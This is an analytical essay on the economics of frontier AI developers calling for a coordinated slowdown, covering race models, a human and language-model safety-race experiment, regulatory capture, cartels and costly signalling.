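Between the cutoffs, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria. At 0.08 each firm would get 6.67 from pacing together and 5.56 from racing together, but the better joint payoff doesn't by itself lead the firms to pace. If the firms are level and only one slows down, it loses ground without reducing the danger, because the faster firm determines the danger. Even a firm with a small lead does worse by slowing down alone. In an example that Fudenberg and Koh work through with other numbers, a leader that paces until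 its rival draws level and then races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing has no reason to accept it.

If each firm instead expects the other to pace, but to race forever once either one stops pacing, then pacing holds without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh found that this threat sustains permanent pacing when progress is fully observable, the danger is between the cutoffs, and pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as the joint race.

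Whether a sincere developer needs a law therefore depends on how great the danger is. Above the upper cutoff, it doesn't need one. Between the cutoffs, it needs some reason to expect its rival to pace. A law could provide that reason, but something weaker might too. Below the lower cutoff, neither firm will pace unless someone forces it to, and neither wants to be forced, because pacing would cut the value of its profits by a fifth.

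In that last case, a disaster rate of 0.02 a year adds up to an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. Two firms that thought only of profit would accept this risk, so the public could need a law at levels of danger where profit-seeking developers would not ask for one.

### Starting late

The firms in the example start at the safety threshold. Pachocki warned in September that real developers may already be past the point where their safety methods are good enough. This is a harder problem in the model, because existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous even if nobody improves them. If both firms advance at g, the speed of safety research, the gap stays constant. To close it, both must advance more slowly than that, and in the pacing profile they stop completely.

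With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.08, two evenly matched firms will pause to let safety research catch up only if that takes less than about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, each firm does better when both keep racing and accept the risk. Firms that delay can therefore lose an agreement they would have kept if they had started earlier.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.10 to 0.04, and at a disaster rate of 0.08 all-out racing stops being an equilibrium. Higher risk and greater patience also favour pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh found that when risk grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can go. Their model also takes the speed of safety research as given, although developers do much of that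 research themselves and could choose to do more.

### What the rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how capable the other is. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival sees only what a developer could do some time ago. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by assuming that a model stays hidden for a period L and affects profits and risk only after its release.

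If both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly starts to race, its rival notices nothing for a period L. By the time the first of the faster models appears, the cheat has a capability lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game. In the simple repeated game, by contrast, detection puts the two players back on equal terms.

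In the table's middle row, where the disaster rate is 0.08, a firm would get 6.67 by keeping the agreement, 5.56 if it cheated and was caught immediately, and 7.69 if it cheated and was never caught. Cheating becomes the better choice once the rival would take more than about 5.6 years to detect it.

The 5.6-year limit depends heavily on the danger. At a rate of 0.06 it falls to about 1.4 years, and at 0.05 there is no room for delay. The limit also depends on the pace of the industry. If profits, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, every limit would be a tenth as long, and 5.6 years would become less than seven months. Since all the rates are invented, these figures show how the limit changes, not what it is for Anthropic and OpenAI.

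Above the upper cutoff, the agreement holds however long it takes to detect cheating, because a firm does not want to race alone even in secret. Below the lower cutoff, even instant detection cannot make the agreement hold. Hidden progress therefore matters only between the two cutoffs, where the firms want to slow down together but each would like to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh expect outside evaluators working inside the companies to help in this range, since the evaluators would reveal progress before release.

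This seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risks. In that older model, each team makes a single choice about safety and cannot respond to what its rival does, so learning that a rival is close only adds pressure to take risks. Here, a firm can use the information to respond when its rival breaks their agreement. If the agreement is to limit the growth of capabilities, a report on a rival's capabilities will both add that pressure and allow the firm to respond to a breach.

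### Stopping first or second

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took this exchange as the starting point for an earlier model, in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. In that model, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

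If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends without a law. The competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and find it best to stop too. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

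This result no longer holds if each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short, both eventually stop, but each would like to stop second, because the last firm to stop keeps slightly better technology forever. Both therefore hold out for a while past the point where they should have stopped. They hold out for less time when the delay is shorter.

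Doubts about the rival are worse. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If each thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are reasonable. With more trust, there are two equilibria, one in which reasonable firms stop immediately and one in which nobody stops. With still more trust, a reasonable firm is willing to stop first, and a race between two such firms is unlikely to go on forever.

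Faster detection can then make a slowdown harder before it makes one easier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is reasonable. That can be enough for a firm to stop because the danger is extreme, with disaster one unit of time away on average if the race continues. If it takes more than about 2.3 units on average to learn that a rival has stopped, the two firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they cannot, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, a reasonable rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worth the risk.

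The example is too stylised to guide policy, but it shows a real weakness in the plan to slow down once others have demonstrably done so. Anthropic attached much the same condition to its proposal for a pause in June. If every developer waits to verify that the others have slowed down, verification alone will not lead any of them to slow down first.

A developer might instead commit to caution first. In a working paper that the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) announced in June, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They also found that firms may keep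 racing when the expected value of success has become negative, as the developers in the previous section's assurance game could.

Rivals can also strike a bargain to avoid a race. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied competition between great powers and described a pact that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The laggard can still resume racing, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. When the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI may well be too close for such a bargain.

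In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the leading developer. If two developers slowed down and a third overtook them, the safety benefit would be lost along with their lead. This is a better argument for a law than any in the two-firm models, because a law can bind companies that have made no agreement.

### People and language models in the race

All of these firms calculate perfectly and know the rules of the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in the firms' position instead. They paired participants online and told each one to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

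Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 token each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 tokens and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

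Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 tokens each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 tokens if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. The 10% group was therefore in something like deadlock, while the other two groups had much to gain from joint restraint. But that restraint was easy to undermine, because in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that one choice carried only a 10% chance of losing everything, and the player could expect 99 tokens.

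Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and based their main analysis on 338. Before collecting data, they registered two predictions, that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

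The figure for the 10% group was 64.0%, and the difference is barely statistically significant. This comparison is weak because the researchers added the 10% group months later, after seeing how the others had behaved, and because its make-up was different. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in results was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

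The rival's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. In the simpler of the regressions that included past moves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The more complicated regressions also showed this effect. Repeated cooperation depends on this kind of behaviour, because a player who copies their rival rewards restraint as well as punishing its absence. But copying also preserves whatever choices the players start with, and people who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it later too.

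The result about the rival's last move is strong enough to take seriously, but the finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, needs another experiment. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but the result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 in one and 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan either analysis in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

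In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human average.

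The models also differed in what they responded to. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is roughly how two identical players would maximize their expected payoffs, and it is a much sharper response to risk than people showed.

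Language models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues examined an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters, and depended on which letter stood for which action. In the models on which they tested this, describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A language model's behaviour in this game thus depends partly on how the game is described to it.

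A company's executives, board and investors decide whether it slows down, so the rates for Claude, GPT and Gemini are not evidence about what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would do. The human results are a better guide to how those people would act, but still a weak one, because the participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, with no staff to keep, no shareholders and no reputation to lose.

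The game also leaves out shared danger and communication, the two things that matter most here. Its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models ruins both firms. This shared danger makes restraint profitable in those models. The players also had no way to propose a joint slowdown, make promises or ask for a rule, so the experiment cannot show whether a public call for caution would have changed a rival's expectations or actions.

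## Second explanation: the rules would raise their profits

A developer with no fear of AI might still ask the government to slow everyone down if the rules would make it richer. The petrol station owners each gained $400 a day from a legal minimum price, and that gain didn't depend on anyone being in danger. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of something like this long before September. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public.

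Rules could raise a developer's profits by costing its rivals more than they cost the developer, by preserving a ranking of developers that favors it, or by letting every developer spend less on the race. Critics tend to treat these effects as the same, but a rule that produces one can prevent another.

### Costs that fall harder on rivals

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit (quoted in Dickinson, 2026). In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson expects much the same of laws for new technologies, because a few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed restriction, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

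A company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If the rule costs competitors much more, they sell less, the price goes up, and the increase brings the company more per sale than the rule costs it.

Suppose three equally good firms sell the same AI service. Each decides how much to sell, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. Each unit costs 10 to provide. If one firm's unit cost is c₁ and the other two have costs c₂ and c₃, then in the Nash equilibrium the first firm sells

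q₁ = (100 − 3c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 4

units and earns a profit of q₁². With every cost at 10, each firm sells 22.5 units and earns 506. Now two of them, the leaders, persuade the government to adopt a safety rule. The table compares three versions of it.

| Rule | Leaders' unit cost | Third firm's unit cost | Price | Each leader's profit | Third firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | 32.5 | 506 | 506 |
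| Hardest on the third firm | 12 | 30 | 38.5 | 702 | 72 |
| Same burden for all | 12 | 12 | 34 | 484 | 484 |
| Third firm exempt | 12 | 10 | 33.5 | 462 | 552 |

The rule that adds 2 to each leader's cost and 20 to the third firm's raises each leader's profit by 39%. Raising all three firms' costs equally lowers the leaders' profits, and exempting the third firm lowers them further. In this example, the leaders gain only if the third firm's cost rises by more than twice as much as theirs, so a rule that is only somewhat harder on small companies would not be worth lobbying for.

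The two leaders together gain 392 from the lopsided rule. The third firm loses 434, and customers lose 387 through the higher price, before counting the rule's effects on safety. The third firm has more at stake than both leaders combined, so one would expect it to object loudly.

Whether real AI rules would be this lopsided depends on what they require. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that audits are fixed costs, which a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot. It adds that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, a cost that would grow with what a company's products do. (Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is either a point in its favour or a very good joke.)

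A fixed cost, however, doesn't raise the cost of each unit sold, so it lowers every firm's profit unless it drives one out. Suppose the third firm is less efficient, with a unit cost of 25 against the leaders' 10. It earns 127 and each leader earns 689. If an audit costs each firm 120, the third firm just survives and each leader's profit falls to 569. If the audit costs 130, the third firm closes and each leader earns 770 after paying for the audit. Audits therefore help the leaders only if they cost more than the weakest rival would earn without them.

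That seems unlikely for the rivals that matter. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that requiring safety testing and disclosure for training runs above $100 million is not a meaningful barrier to entry compared with the cost of the computing. Meta, which by Erickson's figures made over $60 billion in profit last year, could easily afford the auditors. But a duty to monitor how people use a released model, or to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, would fall less evenly. It would cost little to a company that runs the model on its own servers, but an open-weight developer could hardly comply, since anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it. Such a duty would come much closer to the pattern of 2 against 20.

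Karpf complains instead that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a requirement would add almost nothing to Anthropic's costs. This is a fair point about who benefits, but a company that sincerely thought these precautions necessary would also adopt them first and then want everyone else to follow.

### Keeping the current ranking

A freeze could benefit the leading firm even if it raised nobody's costs. Suppose first place in the market is worth 700 a year and second place 300. If the race goes on for another year, the leader has an 80% chance of staying first and a 20% chance of dropping to second, so it can expect 620. A freeze guarantees it 700. If the firm in second place has that 20% chance of moving up and no chance of falling to third, it can expect 380 from the race and only 300 from a freeze, so it should want the race to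 continue.

A second-place firm that is losing ground may also prefer a freeze. If it has a 10% chance of rising to first and a 30% chance of falling to third, the race is worth 265 to it, while a freeze is worth 300. The two leading firms can therefore both want a freeze if a third is gaining on them. Google's gains in November make this less far-fetched for AI than it was in October.

It is hard to tell which company is falling behind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described OpenAI as losing its way in late 2025 while Anthropic pulled ahead, but then judged the contest between them "too close to call". If neither company can be sure of its position, a freeze is useful to them mainly as protection against a third competitor.

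Pacing also differs from a freeze. In an exchange on X in August with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", and that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". The arithmetic supports him. If a follower four months behind keeps its pace while the leaders drop to half speed, it catches up in eight months. If the leaders slow by only a fifth, it takes twenty months. A fixed ceiling on capability, like the thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed, would be worse for a leader that had to wait at it, because followers would reach the same level and compete on price.

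This seems to conflict with Amodei's September essay, which says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Both statements can be true if he meant in September that developers who slow down together keep their places relative to each other, and in August that they all lose ground to those outside the group. But then a self-interested leader has a reason to join, from the September point, and a reason to stay away, from the August one.

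Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) points out that, besides pacing, he supported continued controls on exports of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Slowing the leaders lets Chinese developers catch up, while the controls hold them back, so the two together come closer to freezing the current ranking. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the front-runners wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". His description fits the export controls better than the pacing.

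### Spending less on the contest

Competition in AI is extremely expensive, and developers might want to spend less on it. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow makes this argument most directly in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He thinks a developer can never stop and collect the profits from a model it has paid for, because a rival will release a better one, customers can easily switch chatbots, and the developer must start spending again. He calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

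Developers could make more profit if they all spent less on research. In a simple example, two developers compete for 1,000 in revenue, which they share in proportion to what each spends on research. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends 250, receives half the revenue and makes a profit of 250. If both cut their spending to 125, they still receive half the revenue each, and their profits rise to 375. But if one of them goes back to spending 250, it receives two-thirds of the revenue and makes a profit of 417, while the other makes 208.

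These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma even though they include no danger. The developers would race while asking for a rule that restrained them both, just as two frightened developers would. Doctorow thinks a pact to stop competing would be illegal under antitrust law and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. He thinks warnings about superintelligence are a way to get the government to permit the pact and ban those models. Felstead (2026) also raises the antitrust obstacle in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

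The contest assumes that research only moves customers from one developer to another. Doctorow's evidence for this is thin. He writes on his blog that after a major Claude update, "all of OpenAI's best customers" left for Anthropic almost overnight. Two days later, the same sentence appeared in his newspaper column, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), with "scores" in place of "all". Better models also bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. A slowdown would delay the revenue from those customers, so the more the market grows with capability, the less a joint slowdown would raise developers' profits.

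A slowdown could still reduce the developers' losses. Erickson's column puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggested that a pause would give overstretched developers time to recoup their spending, and a respectable excuse if their models' progress had already slowed. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, also thinks slowing down is in the developers' financial interest, though it would hurt their chip and data-centre suppliers and the financiers behind the boom. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so no share price could show whether their investors agreed.

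Anthropic's contracts count against this theory. Global Times lists commitments of more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years, $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, as well as about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The newspaper cites these as proof that Anthropic does not want to slow down. They are equally hard to reconcile with a plan to save money, because the company would owe much of the money whether or not it was training new models, though it could offset some of the cost by using the computers to serve customers instead.

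American cigarette makers are the best-known case of an industry that profited from restraint. In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were willing to agree to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked for protection from antitrust law so that they could. Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect in January 1971. The industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. E. Woodrow Eckard concluded in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that the ban weakened competition between the companies and that their profit margins rose.

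The savings on advertising did not last. By 1975 the companies were spending $491 million on the kinds of promotion that remained legal, about as much as they had spent in 1970, adjusted for inflation. But the end of cigarette commercials also ended most of the anti-smoking messages, which stations carrying the commercials had been required to air since 1967. The rise in margins may therefore owe as much to the loss of those messages as to lower advertising spending. Similarly, AI developers who agree to limit one kind of spending, for example by capping the size of training runs, may soon compete just as expensively in another.

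Carmakers have held back research, which is closer to what AI developers propose. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled the same year without admitting the allegation. According to the government, they had agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, which brought the deadline forward to the 1966 models, and the carmakers were able to meet it. Because the case never went to trial, no court determined how much the delay had been worth to them.

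In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar arrangement. Between 2009 and 2014 they and Daimler had avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They had agreed, among other things, on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. In *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (2021), Jorge Alé-Chilet, Cuicui Chen and colleagues estimated that the collusion raised the carmakers' profits, while the extra pollution left society worse off. Profits rose partly because companies that broke the pollution rules together could expect smaller penalties.

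Both groups of carmakers held back work that would have protected the public, whereas the AI developers say they want to hold back capabilities so that protection can catch up. The German case is still a reason to be careful about safety standards that rivals design together, because once they have all agreed to meet a standard, they can easily stop trying to exceed it.

### What the critics disagree about

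The people who accuse the developers of self-interest have different ideas about what the developers want. Sacks objects to the rules but not to the slowdown. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (MRC Free Speech America, 2026) reports that in March he complained that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, but conceded that its motive might be ideology rather than a wish to exclude competitors. By August he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Fortune, 2026). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked and ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability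 to discipline the industry.

Doctorow, by contrast, thinks the developers want the slowdown itself and that the danger is a story they tell to get it. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The former OpenAI executive in the headline, Zack Kass, expects the developers to turn the public against open models. But he also said they had found more risk in misaligned AI than they expected, which suggests he doesn't think their concern is all pretence.

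Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, describes Tyler Cowen, an economist often sceptical of AI doom, as challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could act on. This would test whether they believe what they say, which is a separate question from who would profit from the rules.

Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Aidan Gomez, who called the big developers "a cartel by any other name", runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. Liu Dian of Fudan University, who told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that compliance costs would slow competitors more than the leaders, was defending companies that Amodei wants to deny chips. In the three-firm example, the third firm stood to lose 434. Self-interest explains the objections to the rules about as well as it explains the calls for them, and it doesn't by itself make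 either side wrong.

The economist Bruce Yandle named alliances of this kind in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists made the moral case for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, welcomed the laws because they closed the legal shops. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the phrase to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting the chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

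Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but an AI developer may employ both. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believed everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere, and he may well be right. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine, but concludes that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. A company whose employees are all sincere can still end up supporting the version of a rule that suits it if its policy staff find the cheaper version more persuasive.

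### The developers outside the agreement

Any plan to profit from restraint has to deal with firms that refuse to join. In the three-firm example without a safety rule, suppose the two leaders agree to restrict their sales and act as one company, while the third sets its own sales. The price rises from 32.5 to 40, but the third firm expands and earns 900. Each leader earns 450, less than the 506 it earned before the agreement. If all three restrict their sales together, each earns 675.

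An incomplete cartel can therefore be worse for its members than no cartel. Even in a complete cartel, each member has a reason to cheat. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), for example, have often exceeded the limits they agreed to set on oil production. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that the AI companies could do any better, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doesn't want to join a cartel and technology executives seem to be competitive by nature.

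Zuckerberg has been consistent about this. In July, when OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' statement, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" (Semafor, *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*). In September he refused to join the push for pacing, citing liability and competition (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). Meta is rich enough to keep developing AI by itself if Anthropic and OpenAI hold back.

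Open-weight developers are even harder to bring into an agreement. Global Times cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American models, and that other developers had built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Downloads are free, so they are weak evidence of revenue or of how close these models are to the frontier, but they do show that customers have alternatives. When reports surfaced of restrictions on Chinese models, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the restrictions.

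However, followers may not be able to keep up their speed if the leaders slow down, because they learn partly from the leaders' published research and from distilling their models. A follower that learns mostly by copying would slow down when the frontier did, so the leaders would lose less by holding back than an eight-month catch-up implies. An outsider with its own research and computers, such as Meta or Google, would be the greater threat.

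So a voluntary pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would be a poor way to make money. This weakens the simplest version of the capture theory, in which the September appeals were the start of a cartel, but not the version in which they were a request for law, because a law could bind developers outside the pact. A law could also restrict open-weight models, which no private agreement could control.

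Amodei's main answer to the charge of capture is that Anthropic has tried to exempt smaller companies. In his August exchange he cited California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and said that Anthropic favours stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. In the example, a rule that exempts the third firm costs each leader 44, so supporting such an exemption is evidence against the theory if the exempt firm is a serious competitor. A startup far below the threshold usually isn't one. Meta and Google would be covered, as would a successful challenger once it grew past the threshold.

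### Why both motives lead to the same demand

A self-serving leader wants the law to cover capable outsiders because they would otherwise take its customers. In the example, each leader earns 240 more under a rule that falls hardest on the third firm than under one that exempts it. A sincere leader wants the law to cover outsiders because one that overtook the cautious developers would bring the danger back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

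A developer motivated by safety and one motivated by profit would even want the rules to cover the same models. In August Amodei supported testing open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". A model near the frontier is more likely to be dangerous and more likely to win customers from Claude. A weak model is little threat to the public or to Anthropic's revenue, so either kind of developer could exempt its maker and lose almost nothing.

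Sacks's challenge to slow down and ask for nothing in return does not distinguish them either, because a developer that wanted only profit would refuse, and so would a frightened one that could not count on its rivals to slow down too.

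## Third explanation: they are speaking to customers, staff, voters and lawmakers

A developer can benefit from asking for rules even if they never pass. Businesses may prefer to buy from the company that seems more careful, engineers may prefer to work there, and voters who trust it may see less need for a strict law. The developer may still be sincere, since a careful company also gains when people know it is careful.

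### How caution can reveal a careful developer

Outsiders cannot see directly how careful a developer is, just as employers cannot see directly how able a job applicant is. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how education could help employers even if it taught nothing useful. In its example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1, in effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with 1.5 units of education and 1 to the rest. An able worker who gets the education ends up with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Anyone else would end up with only 0.5, so only able workers get the education and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

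Education works here as a costly signal, an action that reveals a sender's type because it costs one type more than another. For AI developers, an action separates the careful from the careless if

cost to a careful developer < reward for seeming careful < cost to a careless developer.

Suppose customers, staff and the public together give a reward of 100 to a developer they believe is careful. A careful developer loses 60 by delaying a model for extra testing, because it has already done much of the work. A careless one loses 150, because the tests turn up faults that take months to fix. With the reward, the careful developer gains 40 overall by delaying and the careless one would lose 50, so only the careful one delays. A larger reward can make a delay less informative, because at 200 both developers would delay and observers could no longer tell them apart.

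Now suppose that a public statement in favour of caution reduces either developer's payoff by 1. Both will make the statement, so the audience cannot tell them apart. If it thinks half of all developers are careful, it gives each of them about 50. Each nets 49, which is much better than the nothing it would get if people took its silence for carelessness. The careful developer is also better off with 49 from talking than with 40 from a delay that would prove it is careful. It has a reason to delay only if people think that fewer than about 41% of developers are careful. Public suspicion can therefore be useful, because it gives careful companies a reason to prove that they are careful.

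The September appeals look more like the statement than the delay, although they carried some risk for the companies, since a call for regulation may lead to regulation. (Whether a statement that carries no risk can convey anything is a separate question.) In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to everything AI developers do that might persuade people their work benefits society. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment is a signal only if the companies that make it also tend to behave ethically. Even if the executives who write such a statement are honest about their intentions, it may not help predict what the company will do.

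Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal tends to make it less reliable. According to a well-known story, officials in British India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If customers start to reward safety delays, a company whose model is late for other reasons has an incentive to call the wait a safety delay.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", has long depended on audiences. In November he explained that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

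This explanation concerns the developers' payoffs. Suppose a safety practice lowers a developer's payoff by 30, and a developer that adopts it alone attracts recruits worth 40 who would otherwise have joined its rival. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −30, −30 | 10, −40 |
| **A does not** | −40, 10 | 0, 0 |

Adopting is the dominant choice for both developers, so both adopt. They end up with the same share of recruits as before, and each is 30 worse off. For the companies this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the public benefits because the companies can't escape it. Both companies would do better if they agreed not to compete on safety, much as the German carmakers agreed not to compete on AdBlue tanks.

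If the practice cost 50 instead of 30, neither developer would adopt it. The race to the top can therefore spread a practice only if it costs less than the recruits and customers it attracts are worth. Outside evaluators or a published safety policy may well meet this condition. A real slowdown probably would not, because a developer that fell behind would lose customers, and many researchers want to work on the best models. This would explain why Anthropic took on embedded evaluators by itself but asked for pacing to be coordinated. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

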